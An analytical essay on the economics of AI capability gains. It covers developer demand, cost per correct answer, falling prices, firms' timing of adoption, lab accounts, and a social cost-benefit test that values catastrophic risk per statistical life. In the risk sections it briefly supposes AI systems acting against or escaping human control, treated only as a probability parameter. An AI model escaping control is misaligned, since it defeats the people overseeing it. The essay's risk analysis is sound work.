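By late 2026, some evidence suggested that developers had become less interested in more intelligent models (The Information, *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*). EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that across the leading labs, a 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score is now associated with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. If the effect compounds, a model would now need a lead of about 38 points to get twice a rival's traffic, up from about 13 in late 2025.

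This is a correlation, as EconoTimes notes, and price or the type of work could explain part of the change. Share of traffic can also differ from share of spending. In late November 2026, models with downloadable weights handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. Customers were therefore paying roughly ten times as much per token for closed models, which suggests that many still found them worth the higher price.

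The management scholar Clayton Christensen used "overshooting" to describe a market leader improving its product beyond what mainstream customers can use. Customers then stop paying for further improvement, and companies compete on price or convenience. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) looked for signs of this in about six weeks of OpenRouter data. Models priced below $1 per million input tokens received about 80% of the traffic, while those at $5 or more received 3.3%. Sorting the same traffic by output-token price changed the shares to 57% and 10.5%.

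Traffic in the top price band rose by 2% while the whole market grew by 68%, so expensive models lost share even though their use did not fall. The 2% figure holds constant the price of one model, which its company had cut from $5 to $2. That cut moved the model's weekly traffic of 1.64 trillion tokens into a cheaper band. Without the adjustment, traffic in the top band appears to have fallen by 34%.

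Two other apparent trends were artefacts of the data. Traffic to several expensive models seemed to drop to zero because OpenRouter's figures name only the top 50 models. Newer versions had picked up almost exactly the traffic of the models that left the list. One popular model crossed a price boundary seven times in 40 days as requests moved between suppliers, which can happen without any supplier changing its price.

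Selland points out that overshooting concerns the capability customers need, while usage data show only the capability they choose. Better usage data would not fix this. A company may pay for the best model out of caution when a cheaper one would do. Usage data can also understate what customers need, because they leave out jobs that no model can do. Suppose a firm uses a cheap model to sort its email and employs lawyers to negotiate contracts because no model is reliable enough. Judging by its usage, the firm would seem satisfied with cheap AI, although it might pay a great deal for a model that could handle the contracts.

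Selland proposes a more direct test. Researchers would take real business tasks, set a passing standard in advance, and try weaker and weaker models to find the cheapest one that passes. This would show which tasks existing models already do well enough. Further gains could be valuable on the tasks that even the strongest model fails.

### Weak links

The bottlenecks in Jones's account of research also occur in ordinary jobs. Consider a job in which someone has to collect data, analyse them and enter the result in a company's software. All three steps must go right, and they succeed or fail independently:

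| Data collection | Analysis | Data entry | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

When data entry fails half the time, perfecting the first two steps adds only 9.5 percentage points. Once data entry works 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 17.1 points. A model can therefore improve a great deal at analysis with little benefit to its users until they have a better tool for data entry. The weak step causes the diminishing returns in the first case, and further progress on the strong steps cannot remove them.

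The benefit of speed has a similar limit. If drafting takes 24 minutes of a 60-minute job, a model that drafts instantly still leaves 36 minutes of work. Doubling drafting speed saves 12 minutes, and any further speedup can save at most another 12 minutes.

In Merali's experiment, the main limit on quality was the person who edited the answers. On tasks that needed other software, the main limit may have been the chat window, since participants had to carry out many steps by hand. Agents could remove the need for those manual steps even if the underlying model stayed the same. The journal version of the OpenRouter study, as quoted in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn AI into usable products as still in their infancy outside a few industries. If so, existing models have yet to deliver some of their value, and a measurement taken today would understate what past improvements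 were worth.

### Thresholds

A small improvement can also be worth much more than previous ones because it makes a model good enough for a job. Suppose that a correct result is worth $100, nobody checks the work, and a mistake costs either $400 or $1,900. A firm uses the model only when it expects to gain:

| Success rate | Value per job if a mistake costs $400 | Value per job if a mistake costs $1,900 |
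|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $50 | $0 |
| 95% | $75 | $0 |
| 99% | $95 | $80 |

Improving from 70% to 80% is worth nothing for either job, since the firm would still do the work another way. Going from 95% to 99% adds only $20 of value on the first job, but it adds $80 on the second because the model becomes worth using there. Someone who looked only at the first job would see diminishing returns and miss the larger gain in the second.

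A few points of accuracy can thus be worth a lot if many jobs have thresholds just above what current models can do, but even a big improvement may make almost no difference if few do. The cost of adoption matters too. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* notes that a firm has to earn back this cost, which is harder if it can use the system for only a small amount of work. A large company might therefore automate a task that a small one still does by hand, even though both have access to the same model.

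The rise of AI agents may be an example of a threshold. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter grew from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, overtaking human use in early February. This happened soon after the release of the models that Simon Willison had described as only slightly better but able to do much harder programming. According to OpenRouter, only a few labs in January and February had models that could work well with this much independence.

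The token figures exaggerate the change, because agents repeatedly reread their earlier work. In October an average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request. Agents' share of spending rose from about a fifth in December 2025 to 54% by November, when they made only 21% of requests. Falling prices and better software for running agents must also have contributed, but customers were still paying for a lot of work that they had previously done without agents or not done at all.

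## When an upgrade pays for the firm that buys or builds it

A company choosing between two models has to weigh the better one's extra successes against its higher price, while a developer deciding whether to train a better model has to estimate how much customers will pay for it before rivals offer the same thing for less.

### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and quality in a single figure:

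cost-of-pass = C / R

A model's cost-of-pass on a problem is C/R, where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a correct answer costs twice as much as an attempt. If the model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six tests. For each problem they counted either the model's cost-of-pass or the estimated cost of hiring a human expert, whichever was lower. A model that fails on hard problems therefore looks expensive, because an expert has to solve them. The average costs per problem for four of the models were:

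| Model | Adding two-digit numbers | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (small) | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (large) | $0.0007 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| o1 (reasoning) | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama model on simple addition, but less than a fifth as much on AIME. Having reasoning models on the market reduced the lowest cost of solving the AIME problems by 81%, while large general-purpose models reduced it by only 0.1%.

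Some common ways of getting better answers from an existing model rarely reduced the cost-of-pass. Majority voting, in which a model answers a question three or four times and the most common answer is used, did not reduce it on any of the six tests. Three answers cost three times as much as one, so the success rate would have to more than triple to lower the cost-of-pass, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds more than a third of the time. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer cut the cost-of-pass by 25% on GPQA Diamond but made no difference on four of the other tests.

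### When failures cost money

Under cost-of-pass, the only cost of a failure is another attempt. That is reasonable when a computer can check the answer, but in most office work a person has to find the mistake and fix it.

Suppose an old model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a new one costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. The old model wins easily on cost-of-pass, at about $0.13 against $0.56. Now suppose that the firm makes one attempt at each task and an employee repairs any failure:

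| Cost of repairing a failure | Average cost per task, old model | Average cost per task, new model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| $1 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| $4 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| $20 | $4.10 | $2.50 |
| $100 | $20.10 | $10.50 |

An upgrade pays when a failure costs more than the extra cost per attempt divided by the gain in the success rate. Here, the new model is cheaper once a failure costs more than $0.40 / 0.10 = $4, or four minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour.

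The threshold rises quickly if each further upgrade costs five times as much per attempt and halves the failure rate:

| Success rate | Extra cost per attempt | Failures avoided per 100 tasks | Pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | $0.40 | 10 | $4 |
| 90% to 95% | $2 | 5 | $40 |
| 95% to 97.5% | $10 | 2.5 | $400 |

A firm that can spot failures cheaply can also try the old model first and use the new one only when the old one fails. If the new model solves everything the old one does and half of what the old one doesn't, the average cost is $0.20 plus a tenth of the repair cost. That is $0.30 less than using the new model for everything, whatever a repair costs.

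### The falling price of a fixed capability

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, measures how quickly a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, it calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates since 2023. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

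A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives an extreme example of falling costs. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a given level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

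If both prices in the example above fell 13-fold, the new model would be worth buying whenever a failure cost more than about 31 cents, down from $4. An upgrade that is too expensive for most work today may be worth it for much of that work next year, even if the model doesn't improve.

Other estimates of the fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts it at five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices per token, adjusted for capability, fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (uncertainty range 10% to 59%). Zhu tracks token prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch tracks the cheapest way to answer a question, which also captures savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu finds no clear fall in the price per completed task either, but his data on this cover only 14 of the 87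 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and he says they cannot test Epoch's result.

Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so a firm that keeps using the same model misses most of these savings.

Firms' bills can also rise while the price of a fixed capability falls, because firms give better models longer jobs. Toby Ord argued from METR's data that the hourly cost of AI work at the frontier might be rising exponentially. He divided the budget a model needed to reach its longest time horizon by that horizon. This overstates the hourly cost, because the budget also has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. By his method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful attempts at tasks of that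 length cost a median of $1.29.

For recent frontier models, a successful attempt at a task near the 50% time horizon costs about 3% of what a person would be paid for the same task, and this share shows no upward trend from one model to the next. Capping spending at one thirty-second of the human cost barely slows the growth in horizons. The 3% figure is probably too low for a typical job, since models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed attempts raises the cost of some reasoning models but does not produce an upward trend.

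### Buying now or waiting

Rapidly falling prices give some buyers a reason to wait. Suppose a firm wants to analyse an archive once, and the job would cost $10,000 with a model that has only just become good enough. If the price falls by 66% in three months, waiting saves $6,600, and the firm should wait if the delay would cost it less than that. Waiting longer can save at most another $3,400.

When work comes in every day, a firm loses the benefit of an upgrade for as long as it waits. If changing models takes only a few minutes, the firm can use today's model now and switch to a cheaper one later. Waiting makes sense only if getting started is expensive and the investment would soon be out of date.

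*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm's choice between deploying AI now and waiting, using two periods. A firm that deploys now pays a set-up cost and earns the benefit immediately, but it captures only part of the next improvement in AI because it has built its system around today's models. A firm that waits earns nothing at first, then sees how good the new models are and deploys only if it is worthwhile.

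For example, say set-up costs $120,000 and today's AI would bring in $100,000 a year. A system built next year would bring in $160,000 if progress is slow and $260,000 if it is fast. Ignoring discounting, the firm's total profit over the two years is:

| Progress | Deploy now, capture 20% of the improvement | Deploy now, capture 80% of the improvement | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $92,000 | $128,000 | $40,000 |
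| Fast | $112,000 | $208,000 | $140,000 |

If a firm's system can't easily take new models, the firm should deploy now when progress is slower but wait when it is faster. Each extra dollar of improvement is worth a full dollar to a firm that waits but only 20 cents to one that has already deployed. A firm whose system can easily take new models should deploy now at either pace.

The model leaves out the option of deploying now and paying to rebuild next year. In the fast case, this would earn $120,000, still less than waiting. But if the first year's benefit exceeded the set-up cost, deploying and rebuilding would always earn more than waiting.

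Uncertainty also makes waiting more valuable. If next year's system were equally likely to bring in $60,000 or $260,000, the average would be the same as in the slow case, but waiting would be worth $70,000 instead of $40,000 because the firm could choose not to deploy the $60,000 system. Tewari, a venture investor, also considers a small pilot that teaches the firm how to use AI. In the fast case, a $10,000 pilot that made the later system 10% more valuable would raise the value of waiting from $140,000 to $156,000. These results come from a simplified model, and Tewari has no data on how much firms learn from pilots.

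### How long a builder stays ahead

For the company that builds a model, falling prices limit how long it can charge extra for being first. Some of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first achieved the same score on a capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model as of 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch.

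Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's time horizons. Both estimates leave out models that labs have not released, so the true technical lead may be longer, but a builder can charge only for the models it sells. If a model costs $1 billion to train and loses its whole price advantage after 93 days, it has to bring in about $10.8 million a day more than its predecessor would have, after running costs, to break even in that time.

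In practice the advantage disappears less abruptly, as closed models' large share of spending on OpenRouter shows. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leading labs' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. These lower prices protect a lab's sales better than its profit margins, since the lab keeps customers partly by charging them less for the same performance.

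### How much training maximises profit

A builder's revenue excludes consumer surplus, so a model can be very valuable to its users and still lose money. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how much a company with no competitors should spend on training. In their model, each customer has a minimum quality below which they will not pay. A better model meets more customers' standards, which lets the company charge more per token, but it also costs more to train and run:

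profit = p × t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

The company sells t tokens at p dollars each. The model has n parameters and is trained on d tokens of text, and E is the number of operations a dollar buys. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and producing a token for a customer takes about two per parameter.

At the most profitable size, making the model slightly larger would add exactly as much to revenue as to costs:

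tokens sold × (rise in price per token − rise in running cost per token) = rise in training cost

Suppose a company expects to sell 100 trillion tokens. If a larger model would let it charge $1 more per million tokens but would cost 40 cents more per million to run, the company could justify spending up to $60 million more on training. A company with a tenth of the sales could justify only $6 million for the same improvement.

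Hao and Merrill then calculate upper bounds on how fast training spending should grow. They assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. The result depends on how strongly the price customers will pay responds to quality, which they represent with a parameter γ (gamma):

| Response of price to quality | Upper bound on yearly growth in spending | The same if hardware stops improving |
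|---|---|---|
| Proportional (γ = −1) | 8.6-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Logarithmic (γ = 0) | 4.1-fold | 3-fold |

The top row follows from their formula, although they print slightly lower figures of 7.59 and 4.66. They compare the bounds with the fivefold annual growth in training compute and conclude that this growth is too fast in the logarithmic case, their default. Such growth could be optimal only if γ were about −0.77 or lower, so that price rose almost in proportion to quality.

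The fivefold figure counts operations, while the bounds apply to dollars, so the two aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which is below both bounds as long as hardware keeps improving. That does not show that the spending pays, because the optimum could be far below an upper bound. The logarithmic bound is especially loose, since the formula for other values of γ gives only about 1.4-fold growth as γ approaches 0. By that formula, 3.5-fold growth requires a γ of about −0.6 or lower. Hao and Merrill's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form: customers must value quality with only mildly diminishing returns.

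If hardware stopped improving, raising compute fivefold a year would require raising spending fivefold a year, which exceeds both bounds. Running out of training text would do more to weaken the case for spending. Once a company has used all the text it can get, its optimal budget falls as hardware improves, because the same training run costs less.

Hao and Merrill leave out competition and any effect better models have on the pace of AI research. They also assume that price cannot rise faster than quality, so their model cannot test Altman's claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence.

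### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how hard it is to judge a builder's investment from its accounts. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes that has little to do with whether its models pay.)

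Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter, which implies a rise of about $5.4 billion. Since the second quarter was profitable, operating costs must have risen by at least $6 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with at least $1.10 of extra costs. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and this spending is growing fourfold a year.

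An operating loss does not mean that the next model is a bad investment, because a company pays to train a model before the model earns anything. Suppose a company trains one model a year, each costing four times as much as the last, and each earns back twice its training cost the following year, after running costs:

| Year | Earned by the previous model | Spent on training the next | Profit or loss |
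|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | – | $32 billion |

The company's losses grow for three years even though every model is a good investment. If the last model earned only $8 billion, the company would lose $3 billion overall, despite doubling its money on the first two. Its accounts for the first three years would be the same either way.

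Revenue growth can overstate or understate the value of new models. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers using existing models more, so crediting all of it to the new models would overstate their value. But without new models, its revenue might have fallen as rivals caught up, so the gain from releasing them could be larger than the rise in revenue. Judging whether the next model is worth its cost therefore requires estimating the firm's revenue with and without it.

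That comparison also depends on what the firm has already committed to spend. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If it cannot cancel those contracts or resell the computing power, skipping a model would save little money. Training the next model could then be the best choice even if signing the contracts was a mistake.

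## Applying a social cost-benefit test to a capability gain

A model that pays for its developer can still be a bad bargain for society, and one that loses money can be a good bargain. The developer's accounts leave out the consumer surplus of its users and the risks it imposes on other people. A social test adds both:

net social benefit = ΔB − ΔC − Δp × H

ΔB is the added benefit to users and others, ΔC is the added cost in resources, Δp is the added probability of a serious harm, and H is the size of that harm in money. Each Δ (delta) marks a difference from a stated alternative, such as keeping the current model or releasing the new one later with better safeguards. If a model could cause several kinds of harm, the analyst subtracts a separate Δp × H for each.

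A cost-benefit test must measure every cost and benefit against the same alternative. If a rival is about to release an equally good and equally risky model, an analyst who counts only the extra risk of having such a model a few months sooner must also count only the extra benefits from those months.

### What can be measured

Experiments like Merali's and surveys like the one Caoui used give rough estimates of the benefit to users. Revenue is a poor substitute because much of it may come from customers who switched from other models. Benefits to people who never use the model, such as patients who take a drug discovered with its help, are mostly unmeasured.

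Resource costs are the easiest term to estimate. They include chips, electricity, buildings and the time of skilled staff, all valued at what they could have produced elsewhere, plus any pollution from generating the electricity.

Evidence on the added probability of harm comes partly from "uplift" studies, which test how much AI helps people with a dangerous task. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these studies typically compare a model's output with what people could find by searching the internet. The studies measure ability, so the analyst still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Researchers write out a scenario, use historical frequencies and expert advice to estimate its parameters for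 a world without language models, and then estimate how much the models add. The method suits cyberattacks, which have a long record, but there is no such baseline for a loss of human control over AI.

Harm is fairly easy to express in money when it involves stolen funds or damaged equipment. Deaths are harder to value, and human extinction is hardest, because people disagree about whether to count those who would never be born.

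### How health agencies test increments

Health agencies already make decisions of this kind. When a new drug appears, they compare it with the treatment patients would otherwise get and calculate an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

ICER = (cost of new − cost of old) / (effect of new − effect of old)

The usual unit of effect is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Suppose the existing treatment costs £10,000 and gives patients an average of 5 QALYs, while a new one costs £16,000 and gives 5.2. The new treatment costs £6,000 more and adds 0.2 QALYs, so its ICER is £30,000 per QALY. Dividing its total cost by its total effect would give a misleadingly low figure of about £3,100 per QALY. For many years NICE, the agency that assesses treatments for England's health service, generally used a limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so this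 treatment would have been at the top of that range.

The $4 per avoided failure at which a firm should switch from the older model to the newer one was also an ICER. A firm can use the ratio because it knows what a failure costs. A public agency would need a unit that covered legal advice, programming and medical research, as the QALY covers both cancer and hip replacements. Benchmark points cannot serve as that unit. The agency would also need a limit on what to pay per unit. A health service can derive one from the care it would have to give up elsewhere in its budget, but society has no fixed budget for AI.

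Timing is another obstacle. A drug stays the same for decades, so a trial lasting several years is still useful when it ends, but most customers would have replaced an AI model by the end of a trial that long.

The ICER is also poorly suited to rare harms to outsiders. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patients who take it, and researchers can subtract them from the QALYs gained. But a trial in which none of 10,000 patients has a given side effect can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. No trial of any size can measure the chance of a single catastrophe that would affect everyone.

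### Putting a price on catastrophic risk

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked with Bloom on research productivity, uses a standard government figure to price such a risk. US agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million when they set safety rules, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

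In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. It can exceed a year's income because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

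The full calculation also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of the period. With spending of *x* per person, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people, and α determines how quickly spending works. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations and discounts the future by 1% a year.

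| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
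| Some weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain values at random, with the initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, cutting the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the best level of spending to zero. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford.

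The weakest inputs are those for how effective the spending is, because Jones assumes a wide range of values and has no measurements to narrow it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, who had not read the paper, raised the same problem, arguing that a sudden large increase in funding might do harm because many people who work on AI risk believe that others in the field have made it worse. Jones's simulations include the possibility that spending has no effect, but not that it increases the risk.

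Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The price he puts on risk is just as useful for deciding whether a particular capability gain is worthwhile.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a new model would bring the United States, with its 340 million people, $100 billion of benefits after resource costs. The gain is worth about $294 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should accept an added risk of death of at most $294 / $10 million, or about 1 in 34,000, for that gain. Across the whole population, that risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

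| Added risk of death per person | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | $96.6 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $66 billion |
| 1 in 34,000 | $100 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | −$240 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | −$3.3 trillion |

The result of the test changes at a risk somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and nobody can estimate the risk from a single model that precisely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If a total risk of 5% were spread evenly over 100 model releases, each release would add a risk of 1 in 2,000 and need $1.7 trillion of benefits to break even. Someone who thinks the total risk is a thousand times smaller would approve any release worth more than $1.7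 billion.

Other assumptions move the break-even point as well:

| Assumption | Added risk that cancels a $100 billion gain |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 34,000 |
| Value of a life $5 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| Harm comes in 20 years, discounted at 2% a year | 1 in 23,000 |
| Harm comes in 20 years, discounted at 7% a year | 1 in 8,800 |
| Future people count for twice as much as present ones | 1 in 102,000 |

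The last row triples the value of avoiding extinction by giving future people the same modest weight as the last row of Jones's results. Someone who counted all the generations that might ever live would accept almost no added risk for a gain of this kind. The table also covers only Americans. If the harm would kill all 8 billion people, each valued at $10 million, the break-even risk falls to 1 in 800,000, though other countries would share in the benefits.

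The calculation treats 10,000 certain deaths as equivalent to a 1 in 34,000 chance that everyone in the country dies. Many people think extinction is worse than the equivalent number of separate deaths, which would make the acceptable risk even smaller.

Safeguards add to the cost of releasing a model but reduce its expected harm. If $1 billion of safety work would halve an added risk of 1 in 34,000, it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. A model that only broke even without the safeguards would therefore be well worth releasing with them.

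### When delay costs lives

The best argument against caution is that delaying better AI could also kill people, by delaying better medicine. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a year's delay postponed a 1% fall in that number, about 30,000 more people would die. In the break-even calculation, that equals a 1 in 11,000 chance of everyone dying. This may overstate the harm of delay, because most of those people would be old and have fewer years left than the average person.

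Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how large a one-time extinction risk would be acceptable in return for AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

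| γ | Acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, higher consumption alone justifies little risk, because it cannot raise well-being above a ceiling. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1% when γ is 2. Longer life does not lose its value in the same way. In the model, halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a much larger chance of dying early in return.

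Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the case with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI had no effect on mortality. It rose from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halved mortality, because all future generations would live longer too.

Small changes in the estimated risk can matter just as much. In a simpler version of the model, Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption and that AI adds 10% to consumption each year. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is above six, so using AI is worthwhile. If γ is 1, people should keep using it for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction during that time. At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio falls to 5, and they should not use AI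 at all.

These results do not justify taking a 29% risk today, because Jones assumes that mortality would halve and leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. The more relevant choice is often whether to use AI now or later. If waiting a year would forgo $100 billion in benefits and lose 30,000 lives, valued at another $300 billion, the wait is justified when the extra year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than about 1 in 8,500.

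### Marginal risk as the baseline

AI companies increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Δp in the formula follows the same reasoning. If a would-be attacker can already get equally good help from another company's model, withholding a new one prevents no harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities. But it also warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, since users can later modify the model and remove its protections.

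Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system acting against human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

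The test's result depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several baselines in use or under discussion, including human performance, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. Of the 13 organisations whose safety frameworks it examined, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to conclude that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

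Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve it.

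Williams and colleagues point out that a competitor's bad safeguards make a developer's own irrelevant only if an attacker knows about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gains no extra advantage from using both models together. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second one with the same fault exposes more people to it. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both nearly doubles the risk.

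### Small steps that add up

Releases that each stay within a limit on marginal risk can still add up to an unacceptable total risk. Suppose a company allows any release that adds no more than a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. After 20 releases at that limit, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If the company's next model would add 2% and exceed the limit, it could instead release four intermediate versions that each add 0.5%.

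Several developers following the same rule multiply the number of steps:

| Developers making 20 releases each | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 10 | 63% |

These figures assume that the risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, so their models may be dangerous in the same circumstances, which would make the total smaller. In the extreme case where all ten companies' models fail together or not at all, the total would stay at 9.5%.

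The full cost-benefit test is less vulnerable to this problem than a simple risk limit, which can lead a company to treat every risk below it as zero. At $10 million per life, a 0.5% risk of killing 340 million people represents $17 trillion of expected harm, more than any ordinary release could justify. If each release brings more benefit than expected harm, compared with the situation just before it, then so does a long series of releases.

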